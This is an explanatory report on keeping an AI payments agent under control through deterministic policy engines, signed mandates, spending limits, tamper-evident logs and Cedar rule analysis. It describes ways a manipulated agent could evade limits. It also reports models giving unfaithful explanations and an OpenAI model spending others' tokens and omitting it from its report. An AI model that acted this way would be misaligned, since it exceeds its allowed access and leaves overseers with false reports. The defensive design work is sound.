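Alice sends a request signed with her key and a certificate, signed by Charlie, that the key is hers. Her proof runs as follows:

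1. Bob trusts Charlie about keys, so Charlie controls the statement "this key is Alice's".
2. Charlie's signature is valid, so Charlie says that the key is Alice's.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give: the key is Alice's.
4. That key signed the request, so Alice says "read foo".
5. Alice controls "read foo", so Bob grants the request.

The statement to be proved was 84 words long and the proof was 123. The basic logical rules, excluding arithmetic, took 46 lines, and the proof-checking algorithm took 1,540 lines of code. That is small for something that guards access, and Bob doesn't need to trust the software that found the proof. Bauer, Schneider and Felten later built a web access system on these ideas, described in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*.

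This division of labour suits a language model, which may be good at finding evidence but isn't reliable enough to judge it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies it to AI agents. Each tool call carries a separately checkable proof that the call is permitted and will preserve the agreed constraints, for every outcome that a model of the tool allows. If that model is inaccurate, the proof may not hold for the real tool.

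The packaging memo is much simpler than a logical proof. It gives the engine references to look up, which is probably enough for supplier invoices because the reasoning is always the same. Both approaches usefully limit the agent to choosing which evidence to present, so it can't add to the rules or forge other people's signatures.

The agent can collect signed documents showing that the goods arrived, but no such document shows that nobody has paid for them yet. Appel and Felten had a similar problem showing that a permission had not been withdrawn, and suggested short-lived lists of withdrawn permissions. The firm's policy engine can avoid the problem by checking the firm's ledger just before it signs.

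### Why a memo must never raise a limit

The safest rule lets a memo cause a request to be refused or sent to a person, but never lets it raise a limit. To apply this rule, the policy engine makes one decision from the payload and the spending rules and another from the checks on the memo, then applies the stricter one. It refuses any request whose memo is missing or unreadable.

| Request | Spending rules alone | Checks on the memo | Result |
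|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000, all records match | Allow | Pass | Allow |
| $4,000, no delivery recorded | Allow | A person decides | A person decides |
| $4,000, invoice already paid | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| $9,000, all records match, supplier threatens to stop deliveries tonight | A person decides | Pass | A person decides |
| $30,000, memo claims an order from the chief executive | Refuse | Any result | Refuse |

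Spending limits let the firm calculate its worst case without knowing how persuasive the agent is. Even if an attacker takes over the agent and forges every memo perfectly, the agent can spend no more than $10,000 in a day and $40,000 in a week without human approval.

Suppose a good enough memo could double the daily limit, and a language model judged the memos and caught 95% of false ones. An attacker who could submit 20 differently worded memos would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent. These figures are invented, but people have already persuaded language models that guarded funds to release them.

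The $9,000 payment has to wait for a person even though its evidence is perfect, which is a real drawback. If this happens every week, the firm should raise the limit openly, with the second factor and the 48-hour wait, and accept a larger worst-case loss.

Nothing the agent writes may raise a limit, but good evidence can qualify a payment for a higher limit under a rule that a person approved. For example, the firm could have a rule that allows payments of up to $8,000 when the purchasing manager has signed the order. The manager's signature would satisfy that rule. Proof-carrying authorization works similarly. A proof turns a refusal into access, but Alice's proof gives her only the access that Bob's rules and Charlie's signature had already given her.

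A firm can break this principle without noticing. Suppose it sets a limit of $5,000 for supplies and $15,000 for emergency repairs, and the engine reads the category from the memo's `code` field. The agent can then triple its limit by changing that field. The engine has to take the category from the purchase order or the payee list instead.

The rule also doesn't stop a well-written memo from swaying the person who decides an escalated request, or a manipulated agent from delaying payments to honest suppliers by submitting bad memos for their invoices.

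### Signed mandates and reason codes

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines a standard form for the user's instruction, called a mandate. The protocol covers purchases the user approves on the spot and purchases the agent makes while the user is away, such as buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

In AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent drafts a mandate and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that the language model doesn't control. Software then signs it with a key that the agent can't use on its own. If the agent will make the purchase while the user is absent, the signed mandate is "open", meaning that it contains constraints and names the key of the agent that may use it. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact transaction and sends both mandates to whoever has to check them. The check fails if the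 closed mandate breaks a constraint or the checker doesn't recognise one. One sample mandate allows a single pair of gold sneakers from one merchant and expires after an hour.

The purchasing manager's instruction could be an open mandate, which would prove that she had permitted this kind of payment. The firm would still need the delivery record to know whether the boxes had arrived. After a successful purchase, AP2 has the agent itself narrow the open mandate, often so far that it can't be used again. A manipulated agent might skip this step, so the engine needs its own record of the payments already made under each mandate.

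Google Cloud uses stated reasons to control access to encryption keys, where the decision has to be automatic. According to *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, its systems attach a reason code to each use of an enrolled key. Some packages only let the customer see the codes in a log, while others let the customer set a policy that allows or denies access by code. For example, the customer could allow access by its own staff and deny access for legal requests from third parties.

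A fixed list of codes is much easier for a program to handle than prose, but the reason for a request doesn't always fit one of the codes. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists a dozen. One means that no justification is available, perhaps because of a bug. Another is a catch-all used when a technical fault prevents a more precise code. Google recommends allowing the catch-all to avoid outages, but it can cover some access by Google's own support staff. A customer who denies the specific code for that access might therefore still allow some of it.

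Google also produces the codes, including those for its own staff, so the customer relies on Google Cloud's stated commitment to protect the integrity of the justifications. Unlike a large company with contracts and a reputation to protect, an AI agent can't make such a commitment, which is another reason for the engine to work out a payment's category from the firm's records.

### Written reasons for US federal payments

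The United States government has tried something close to a compulsory memo on a large scale. Recipients of federal money request payments through the Treasury's ASAP system. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Payment Justification Feature*, every request since 19 May 2025 has needed a written justification of up to 300 characters. The document lists two errors, one for a blank field and one for forbidden characters. For some accounts, the agency that provides the money also reviews requests.

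The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs a similar system, which allows 1,000 characters for the justification. The Department of Labor's *Payment Management System Mandatory Payment Request Justification* (2025) requires recipients who use the HHS system to name the programme, give the dates and list amounts that add up to the total. Staff must act within three business days and can ask for clarification, but they don't require supporting documents. A reviewer can therefore check little from the text alone beyond whether the amounts add up.

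Both requirements follow from an executive order that set up a cost-cutting programme under the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). According to the Advisory Board (2025), DOGE said its review of the payments, called Defend the Spend, would let the public see spending line by line. The Department of Labor says DOGE publishes the justifications online.

There seems to be no published measurement of the improper payments that HHS's justification requirement has stopped. In an April 2025 letter, Rep. DeGette and other members of Congress asked HHS whether it had identified improper payments or studied the costs before it began requiring justifications (Rep. DeGette's office, 2025).

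The best-known estimate of the time this takes comes from COGR, an association of research institutions whose members have to write the justifications. COGR took DOGE's count of 107,497 transactions in 35 days and assumed at least 30 minutes for each, which gives about 53,749 hours of work for recipients and agencies. That total covers all of Defend the Spend, not just ASAP. At ten minutes each, it would be about 17,900 hours.

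COGR also reports payments that arrived months late. Former officials told Bloomberg Law that the process was slowing money for training programmes (*DOGE Orders Labor Agency to 'Defend the Spend,' Slowing Grants*, 2025). But the new text field came with a new layer of staff review and, by some accounts, political sign-off, so the delays can't be blamed on the writing alone.

The content of the justifications also gives little reason for confidence. NIH, the government's medical research agency, asks for a detailed explanation of each payment. Yet one of its examples of an appropriate answer, reproduced by COGR, would fit almost any research payment. It says that the money supports projects by "furthering the achievements of the research goals and objectives specific to each grant".

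Written reasons cannot replace records, and records can be missing even when the rules require them. *Watchdog questions EPA oversight of grant reimbursements* (Chemnick and Guillén, 2026) reports that auditors of two Environmental Protection Agency grant programmes found the required documentation missing for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

A rule that requires only prose would be even weaker for an AI agent. A person has to spend time writing a justification and may be embarrassed if it is false, but a language model can write 300 plausible characters for any payment with almost no effort. A program can also easily look up an order and a delivery record, and these give the firm something it can check.

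### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers have tested whether language models' explanations match what influenced their answers. In a typical experiment, they ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. They call the explanation unfaithful if it doesn't.

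In a 2025 study, Anthropic ran such tests on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged some types of hint in as few as 25% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied that the question contained a hint but used it anyway.

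*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a follow-up study, tested 12 models with publicly available weights on six types of hint and compared each model's chain of thought with its final answer. Hints appeared in the chain of thought more often than in the answer, and almost never in the answer alone. Models were fairly likely to disclose that they had followed a user's opinion, but tended not to disclose their use of hints that raised ethical problems.

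Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the test used only one type of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but also cites work showing that models sometimes settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning afterwards.

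The 25% figure comes from test questions and from models released in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often a current agent would misstate its reason for a payment. The gap between a model's reasoning and its answer is more relevant, because the memo is closer to an answer. When OpenAI's internal model spent someone else's test tokens, for example, it discussed permission in its reasoning but left the spending out of its final report.

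The firm could therefore keep the agent's chain of thought for auditors, who may find something there that the memo omits. But the firm shouldn't make approval easier when the chain of thought looks innocent, since it may be incomplete. Schrock's draft similarly treats the agent's stated reason as a claim, not as evidence of the agent's internal state.

### Receipts and tamper-evident logs

An auditor has to know that nobody changed the memo or the decision afterwards. In Farley's format, the system that makes a decision signs a receipt that records the time, the result and a hash of the rules in force. Each receipt can also include a hash of the previous receipt. If someone alters receipt 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in receipt 51.

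Even if each receipt includes the hash of the one before it, someone with the signing key can rewrite a receipt and every later one, or delete the last ten and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. A simple remedy is to send the latest hash to an outside auditor every night, so that any rewritten or shortened chain will conflict with the auditor's copy.

Schrock uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. To prove that the log contains a particular receipt, the firm supplies the hashes along the path from that receipt to the top. Schrock's example log has 90,210 entries, so a proof takes at most 17 hashes. The auditor doesn't have to see the other payments.

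The log should include rejected requests, since a run of them may be the earliest sign that someone is manipulating the agent. AP2 requires a signed receipt whether the checker accepts or rejects a mandate, and Schrock has the approver sign denials as well.

A receipt for a decision doesn't prove that the payment was made. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) makes this distinction for a method that proves a request satisfied a policy without revealing the private details. The firm therefore needs to record the transaction's blockchain identifier once the $4,000 has moved. It should also keep copies of the order, delivery record and invoice as they stood at the time, because Farley's receipts contain only hashes and references. If the warehouse later corrects its count to 1,800 boxes, a hash will show that the record changed but not what it contained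 before.

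## The policy engine: how a request is allowed, refused or escalated

The policy engine compares each signing request with the firm's rules and returns one of three decisions. It allows the payment, refuses it or escalates it, which means passing it to a person. In symbols:

decision = f(request, rules, state)

The request is the payload and its memo, and the rules are the limits and lists the firm has written. The state is everything else that can affect the decision, such as the time, the account balance and the payments of the past seven days.

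Some designs have more outcomes. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a general architecture for systems of agents, adds "modify", which lets the engine change a request, and can attach obligations to any decision. Modifying is risky for invoices. If the engine cut a $6,000 payment to $5,000, the supplier would be $1,000 short without anyone having decided to underpay. Obligations are more useful, and the firm already has one in its rule that an approved payment to a new payee must wait 24 hours.

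### What a deterministic decision is good for

A policy engine can easily stop being deterministic by accident, for example if it reads the clock or a market price halfway through a decision. It should therefore record the time and any prices as part of the state.

An auditor can then replay an old decision by running the function again with the same request, version of the rules and recorded state, and comparing the result with the log. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody could verify the log otherwise, because the same steps might lead to different decisions on different runs. Alqithami proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record" so that auditors could check decisions across different systems.

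Testing also becomes more useful, because an engine that refuses a request in a test will refuse it in use under the same rules and state. A language model may miss an attack it caught before. If the rule language is simple enough, a program can even check the rules against every possible request at once.

A deterministic engine can still enforce a wrong rule. If someone enters a limit of $50,000 instead of $5,000, the engine applies the wrong limit every time, and replaying a request gives the same wrong result. Determinism also lets an attacker learn by trial that $5,000 passes and $5,001 doesn't, so the firm should set limits that keep possible losses acceptable even if an attacker knows them.

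### AESP's eight checks

Wang's AESP, the protocol for agents that spend on a person's behalf, makes its decision with eight checks. An agent can have several policies, each with its own conditions, and the engine tries them one by one:

```
decide(request, policies, state):
  for each policy of this agent:
    1. if amount > the policy's cap per payment:         try next policy
    2. if the time is outside the permitted hours:       try next policy
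    3. if there is a payee list and payee is not on it:  try next policy
    4. if there is a network list and network not on it: try next policy
    5. if there is a method list and method not on it:   try next policy
    6. if first payments need review and this is one:    try next policy
    7. if balance - amount < the minimum balance:        try next policy
    8. if the amount does not fit the day, week and
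       month budgets (if it fits, reserve it):           try next policy
    return approved
  return review_required
```

For the $4,000 payment to the packaging supplier, the first two checks compare the amount with a cap and the time with the permitted hours, which may run past midnight. The next three check the payee, the blockchain and the type of operation against lists of what is allowed. In AESP, an empty list means no restriction, so clearing the payee list to lock the agent out would instead let it pay anybody. The firm's engine should treat an empty list as allowing nothing.

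The sixth check sends the agent's first payment under the policy to a person for review. It doesn't consider whether the agent has paid that payee before, so after one successful payment, the agent can pay any other address on the list for the first time without review. The third check is closer to the firm's rule about new payees, because it sends any payment to a payee who isn't on the list to a person for review.

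The seventh check is whether the payment would leave a minimum balance in the account. If the firm set that minimum at $20,000, the supplier's payment would pass if the account held $24,000 but not if it held $23,000.

The last check adds the amount to the agent's running totals and reserves the money if the new totals are within the agent's limits. It has to come last because if it ran earlier and another check then failed, the engine would have set aside $4,000 for a payment it hadn't approved. The other seven checks could run in any order without changing the decision.

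The algorithm can return only "approved" or "review required", so it never refuses a request outright. The firm refuses anything above $25,000, but a request for $30,000 still goes to a person, who might approve it by mistake. The engine should check this limit before any policy that could permit the payment.

Wang's evaluation, which has no results yet, sets two targets. The engine should automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised requests, and block or escalate at most 5% of legitimate ones. The planned test has 1,000 attack requests and 500 legitimate ones. About 950 of the attacks break at least one condition by design, so any correct implementation should stop roughly 95% of all the attacks. The legitimate requests all comply with the conditions. The test could find programming errors, but it can't show how often a real attacker would break the rules. The other 50 attacks are more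 interesting because each request is within the rules on its own, as in a burst of payments that uses up the daily allowance in minutes.

As written, the full protocol also can't meet the 90% target, because it sends every failed request to a person and Wang doesn't count an escalation as a block. Only a comparison version that silently drops failed requests could meet it.

### Counting any 24 hours

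The firm's daily limit of $10,000 covers the 24 hours before each request. Suppose the agent pays $4,000 at 09:00 on Monday and $4,500 at 15:00:

| Time | Request | Already spent in the past 24 hours | Total with this request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 | Allow |
| Monday 15:00 | $4,500 | $4,000 | $8,500 | Allow |
| Tuesday 08:30 | $3,000 | $8,500 | $11,500 | Escalate |
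| Tuesday 09:01 | $3,000 | $4,500 | $7,500 | Allow |

The last row is for the case where nobody approved the 08:30 request. By 09:01, Monday's first payment is more than 24 hours old and no longer counts. At exactly 09:00, the result depends on whether a payment made exactly 24 hours earlier still counts. The rules should specify this, or two versions of the engine could give different results for the same request.

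A limit per calendar day is easier to program, because the engine needs only one counter, reset at midnight. But the agent could make two payments of $5,000 at 23:58 and two more at 00:01, which is $20,000 in three minutes. AESP's daily and weekly limits are rolling, but its list of conditions defines the monthly limit by calendar month. The monthly limit therefore has the same weakness at the end of each month, although the weekly limit still restricts how much the agent can spend.

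A rolling daily limit still lets the agent spend the full amount at once. Wang warns that an attacker could queue payments for the moment the permitted hours begin and use up the remaining daily budget within seconds. Adding a limit over a shorter window would slow the attacker down. Cobo, a wallet company, offers rolling windows of one hour, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days. If the firm added a limit of $5,000 in any hour, an attacker would need at least an hour to take $10,000, and somebody might notice in the meantime.

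### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose the agent has spent $5,000 of its $10,000 and two requests for $3,000 arrive together. Only one of them fits.

| Step | Engine that checks first and records later | Engine that checks and reserves in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request A: reads a total of $5,000 | Request A: reads $5,000, reserves $3,000, allows |
| 2 | Request B: reads a total of $5,000 | Request B: reads $8,000 |
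| 3 | Request A: $8,000 is within the limit, allows | Request B: $11,000 is over the limit, escalates |
| 4 | Request B: $8,000 is within the limit, allows | |
| Spent without a person | $11,000 | $8,000 |

Each calculation in the middle column is right given what the engine has read, but by step 4 the total is out of date. With ten such requests instead of two, the agent could spend $35,000. AESP avoids this by processing no other request between the check and the reservation.

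In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) deliberately produced this fault in agents' budgets for language model fees. Sub-agents that shared a budget without proper locking overspent in all 30 runs, but never did with a correct lock. Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public software projects, but the search looked for failures, so the count doesn't show how common they are. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as Khan's more elaborate program. The elaborate program is useful with several agents because a programmer who accidentally copies a budget gets an error before the code can run.

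*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, counts only settled or used payments toward daily spending, so abandoned requests don't reduce the budget. But unless the system also reserves money for payments in progress, the next budget check won't include them.

Reservations tie up more money than necessary when the final price is unknown. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost of a language model call, since nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. The firm doesn't have this problem with invoices because each one states an amount.

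*Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives a short proof that reservations keep spending within a budget. For each payment instruction j, let r_j be the amount reserved, u_j the most that the instruction permits, and a_j the amount actually taken. If the engine always reserves before it issues the instruction, and the payment provider respects the instruction's limit, then

a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j

The engine issues a new instruction only if the total reserved, including the new reservation, is within the budget. The total taken can't exceed the total reserved, so it stays within the budget too.

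The engine can guarantee that the authorised amount u_j is no more than the reserved amount r_j, but whether the actual charge a_j stays within u_j depends on the payment provider. Some providers let a charge exceed the authorised amount by a tolerance, which the engine must also reserve. If a provider allowed 20% extra on a $100 charge, the engine would reserve $120. The USDC contract transfers exactly the amount in the signed payload, so the firm can reserve $4,000 for a $4,000 invoice.

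### When several rules apply

A burst pipe floods the warehouse, and the firm adds a temporary rule that lets the agent pay one repair company up to $8,000, but keeps the general limit of $5,000. How the engine combines the two rules determines whether the agent can pay the company $6,000 by itself.

| Method | How it works | $6,000 to the repair company |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule may permit | One rule that permits the payment is enough | Allow |
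| All rules must permit | The payment has to pass every rule | Escalate |
| The strictest limit wins | The engine uses the lowest figure for each limit | Escalate |

AESP uses the first method. It lets the owner give an agent small, specific permissions, such as one for each supplier. The drawback is that the most generous matching policy always applies. If nobody removes the repair rule or gives it an expiry date, it will still allow $8,000 payments next year.

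The firm needs to know how its policy engine combines rules before it can tell whether a change loosens them. If permission from any one rule is enough, adding a rule can only increase the range of payments the agent can make, but if all rules must permit a payment, adding one can only reduce that range.

AESP keeps one running total for each agent and asset, and compares it with the limits in each policy. Two policies with daily limits of $10,000 and $15,000 therefore let an agent spend up to $15,000 a day in total. If each policy had its own total, the agent could spend $25,000 a day.

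The policy engine in Cobo's commercial wallet first checks whether the agent's current task permits this type of operation, then applies the rules, then checks the spending totals. A denial at any stage ends the process, and a rule can also send the request to the owner. When Cobo refuses a payment, the reply can include the current total, the limit and the time when the window resets. An honest agent can use this to wait and try again, while an attacker can use it to see how much he can still take, though he could also have found that out by trial and error.

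Coinbase's policy engine evaluates rules in order. A rule matches only if all its conditions are true, and it then accepts or rejects the request. If no rule matches, the engine rejects the request. Rules can't escalate a request, so the firm would have to build that part itself. The firm should also check what happens when two rules match. If the first match decides, a broad "accept" placed above a narrow "reject" would keep the second rule from ever taking effect. Rules can also govern the signing of bare hashes, but the engine can't inspect these, so the firm should not write a rule that accepts them.

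When more than one limit applies, Circle uses the strictest. If the firm set a daily limit of $10,000 for all blockchains and $6,000 for Base, the agent could spend up to $6,000 a day on Base. Circle also requires the limit per payment to be no higher than the daily limit, the daily no higher than the weekly, and the weekly no higher than the monthly. This catches some typing errors, such as an extra zero in the daily limit.

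A sensible combination for the firm is to let specific rules permit payments but have general prohibitions override them all. The repair rule could then raise the limit for one company, but no rule could permit a payment above $25,000.

### Cedar: rules that a program can analyse

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing access rules, allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). Otherwise it denies the request. The order of the rules makes no difference.

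The firm's rule for automatic payments could look like this, with amounts in millionths of a dollar, as in the payload:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payables",
  action == Action::"payAlone",
  resource in PayeeList::"known"
) when {
  context.amount <= 5000000000 &&
  context.spent24h + context.amount <= 10000000000 &&
  context.spent7d + context.amount <= 40000000000
};

forbid (principal, action, resource)
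when { context.amount > 25000000000 };
```

Cedar doesn't store earlier payments, so the policy engine has to calculate `spent24h` and `spent7d` and supply them with each request. Cedar also can't return "escalate", but the engine can use two checks to decide when to escalate. It first uses Cedar to check whether the agent may pay alone. If Cedar denies that, the engine checks whether the agent may pay with a person's approval. It escalates the payment if Cedar allows the second check and refuses it if Cedar denies both.

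According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. This is safe for a permit rule, because the payment loses a reason to go through, but it can be dangerous for a forbid rule. Suppose the firm forbids any payment whose `already_paid` field is true. If the ledger is down and the field is missing, the forbid rule causes an error, Cedar ignores it, and a permit rule may let the firm pay the invoice twice. If the permit rule itself required `already_paid` to be false, the same fault would block the payment. Cedar's validator catches most such mistakes in advance by comparing the rules with a description of the data.

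Cedar's designers left out loops and stored state so that software could translate any set of rules into a logical formula. A program called an SMT solver then looks for values that make the formula true, or proves that there are none. To find out whether a change loosens the rules, the solver gets this question:

Is there a request that the new rules allow and the old rules deny?

The solver checks whether the changed policy allows any request that the old one refused. If so, it can produce an example. If not, the change doesn't let the agent do anything new. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because the tests may miss the one request that matters. In experiments by Cutler and colleagues, translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

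Automated analysis of rule changes is useful because people misread rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The analysis labels the new rules "more permissive". AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes other checks, which find permit rules that can never match or that a forbid rule always cancels.

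The answers are reliable only if the translation is correct. Cutler and colleagues found several bugs while writing machine-checked proofs for important parts of Cedar. Torlak (2026) warns that small mistakes in a new kind of analysis can silently make its answers wrong, and that testing often misses them. Torlak's *SymCert* is a framework for proving such analyses correct.

For the firm, the analysis could prove that the rule never allows an automatic payment that would take `spent24h` above $10,000, but not that the engine calculated `spent24h` correctly. If two simultaneous requests both arrive with an outdated total, the firm can exceed its limit even though the Cedar rule works correctly.

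In March 2026, an AWS service that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar rules became generally available, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers can describe a rule in ordinary English and have a language model translate it. The model takes no part in later decisions, and the analysis rejects obvious errors, such as a rule that permits everything. But a person still has to read the rule, because the analysis would not catch a logically valid rule that says $50,000 where the customer asked for $5,000.

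### The most the agent can spend alone

Suppose an attacker controls the agent completely and can forge every memo, but can't touch the engine or the signer. For a period of length T, the agent can spend without a person at most the smaller of

- $10,000 × (T divided by 24 hours, rounded up)
- $40,000 × (T divided by 7 days, rounded up)

This gives $10,000 for 24 hours. For 7 days it gives $40,000, because the weekly limit is lower than seven times the daily limit. The $5,000 limit per payment doesn't change either figure, but it means the agent needs at least two payments to spend $10,000.

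The attacker can spend $10,000 immediately and again after 24, 48 and 72 hours, so the $40,000 could be gone in three days. The limits then block further payments until the first ones are a week old.

After that he can start again. At this rate, he would empty the $200,000 account in 31 days if nobody noticed. The daily and weekly limits only slow the loss, so the firm also needs a monthly limit or someone who reads the statements. A monthly limit of $60,000, for example, would leave at least $140,000 in the account after 30 days, less any payments a person had approved.

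The actual loss would probably be smaller than these upper bounds. The agent can pay only known payees on its own, so an outside attacker gains nothing unless he controls one of their addresses. If the agent overpays a genuine supplier, the supplier may return the excess.

The bound also applies to the amount signed, which can differ from the amount that leaves the account in the same period. If signatures stayed valid for a month, the agent could collect $10,000 worth on each of four days and then use them all at once. If they expire after ten minutes, as in the sample request, no more than $10,000 can leave the account in any period of 23 hours and 50 minutes.

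### Ways to lose more than the limit

The calculation assumes that every payment appears in the running total, at its real value.

Token approvals break the first assumption, because they let another address take money later. Circle counts the full approval against the daily limit when the agent submits it. Suppose the agent approves $10,000 for a trading service on Monday, which uses up Monday's limit. If the service takes the money on Thursday and the agent also spends its normal $10,000, then $20,000 leaves the account that day, although the total counted for the week is still correct.

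Approvals that existed before the firm set its limits are worse, because no total includes them. Circle warns that a spender can use an existing approval without passing Circle's checks. Circle's list of permitted contracts doesn't prevent this, because it only restricts which contracts the agent can call. If the list includes the USDC contract, the agent can also approve any new spender unless a separate rule restricts recipients. In AESP, freezing the agent doesn't cancel its approvals. For supplier payments, the firm should refuse all approvals and cancel any old ones before the agent starts work.

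A wrong price feed can make the second assumption false. An account that holds only dollar tokens hardly needs a price feed, but a firm that also holds ether, Ethereum's currency, needs one to apply a limit set in dollars. If ether trades at $4,000 and a faulty or manipulated feed reports $400, a $10,000 limit lets the agent send 25 ether, worth $100,000.

AESP avoids this by setting a separate limit for each asset in that asset's own units, but this leaves no limit on their combined value. An agent that may spend 10,000 USDC and 2.5 ether a day can spend $20,000 worth a day when ether is at $4,000, and more if the price rises.

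Some assets may have no limit. Circle's transfer limits cover only USDC and EURC, a token that tracks the euro. A limit like that wouldn't have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its own LOBSTAR tokens. AESP has a safer default, because a policy can automatically approve an asset only if it states a limit for that asset. The firm can also keep assets without a limit out of the agent's account.

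If each agent has its own limit, agents that share an account can together spend more than any one limit allows. Three agents with a daily limit of $10,000 each can spend $30,000 in total. AESP prevents this for agents that create helpers. A helper's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and the engine also subtracts the helper's payments from that budget, so the whole group stays within the first agent's limits. If the firm's agents are independent, the engine should keep a single total for the account.

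Circle's limits apply to each wallet, and a user can have up to five agent wallets. Five funded wallets with a daily limit of $10,000 each would therefore allow $50,000 a day. Circle also lets users import an ordinary wallet from its private key, but warns that its spending policies don't apply to such wallets.

### Payments that satisfy every rule and are still wrong

Suppose a supplier delivers $9,000 worth of goods on one order and sends two invoices for $4,500 each. Both invoices match the order and the delivery, both are under the $5,000 limit for payment without human review, and together they fit the daily limit. The agent pays them without review, although the firm wanted a person to see any payment of that size. The engine could apply the $5,000 limit to the whole order instead, but a dishonest employee could then split the order. A stricter rule, such as a weekly limit for each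 supplier, would make this harder but would also flag normal spending in some weeks.

A fixed rule often can't be right because it doesn't account for the purpose of the payment. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider a personal assistant that can send money. If the user asks it to refund the person who sent money last week, the payment is part of the task. If the user only asks for a summary of the inbox, the same payment is theft. A fixed rule has to permit the payment in both cases or forbid it in both.

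Sapien, a system developed at Google, has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious email can't influence the policy. For the refund, the policy would require the agent to look up recent transactions first. The agent could then send money only to someone who had paid the user in the past week, and only in an amount that appears in those transactions. This is much more restrictive than a general permission to send money. In tests, such policies ruled out most attacks, but not all.

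Even so, the policy can be looser than what the user meant. If two people sent money last week, the agent might refund the wrong one. Tiffany and colleagues also point out that a vague request leads to a broad policy, and that some conditions are hard to write as exact rules, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For those, Sapien can ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question, but the decision is then no longer deterministic.

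The firm's policy is easier to write than a general assistant's because its agent does only one thing. Each purchase order already says whom to pay, how much and for what, and a person wrote it before the invoice arrived. The order is therefore a kind of policy for a single task, and no language model is needed to write it. But it doesn't show that the firm has since lost the customer who needed the boxes, or that paying this invoice three weeks early will leave too little for wages. The firm could add a rule about due dates once it had thought of the second problem. Only the limits restrict wrong payments that nobody has thought of, and they would let up to $10,000 of them through in a day.

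## How well fixed rules have worked: automated trading and tests on agents

Wang has not yet tested AESP against its targets, and there is little public evidence on how often policy engines stop bad payments by agents in real use. Stockbrokers have a longer record with fixed checks, because their programs were sending orders faster than anyone could read long before language models could use tools. Researchers have also tested AI agents under fixed rules, but only with pretend money.

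### The Market Access Rule

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The packaging firm's rules do much the same with running totals, a limit per payment and a search for earlier payments of the same invoice.

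The rule contains no dollar figures. Each broker chooses its own limits, reviews its controls at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that those controls comply with the rule.

A broker's controls must reject a bad order automatically, before it reaches the exchange. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rules out "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and immediately sends a cancellation. The order might trade before the cancellation arrives. This method would be even worse for payments, many of which can't be cancelled.

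The broker must also keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control". It may use software from an exchange or another company, but only the broker may adjust the limits. A customer can't raise its own credit limit, because it might want to spend more than the broker can safely allow. The agent is in the same position as the customer. A firm that rents a policy engine from a wallet company should likewise choose the limits itself and find out how the engine applies them.

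A broker that uses several exchanges can divide a customer's limit among them, for example by splitting $5 million into $3 million on one exchange and $2 million on another. This avoids checking two simultaneous requests against the same out-of-date total, because the check on each exchange doesn't depend on what the customer has spent on the other. The drawback is that the customer can't use the second exchange's $2 million on the first, even when little is being traded there.

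### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the software made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake.

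The fault was in a program that split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed a new version on only seven of the program's eight servers. The new version reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 the company moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never tested the function again. When customers' orders switched Power Peg on in 2012, it kept sending new orders because it couldn't detect that the original ones were complete.

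Knight checked its orders mostly before they reached this program, when the 212 customer orders were still harmless. It did not compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. One price check applied inside the program, but not to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included these 212.

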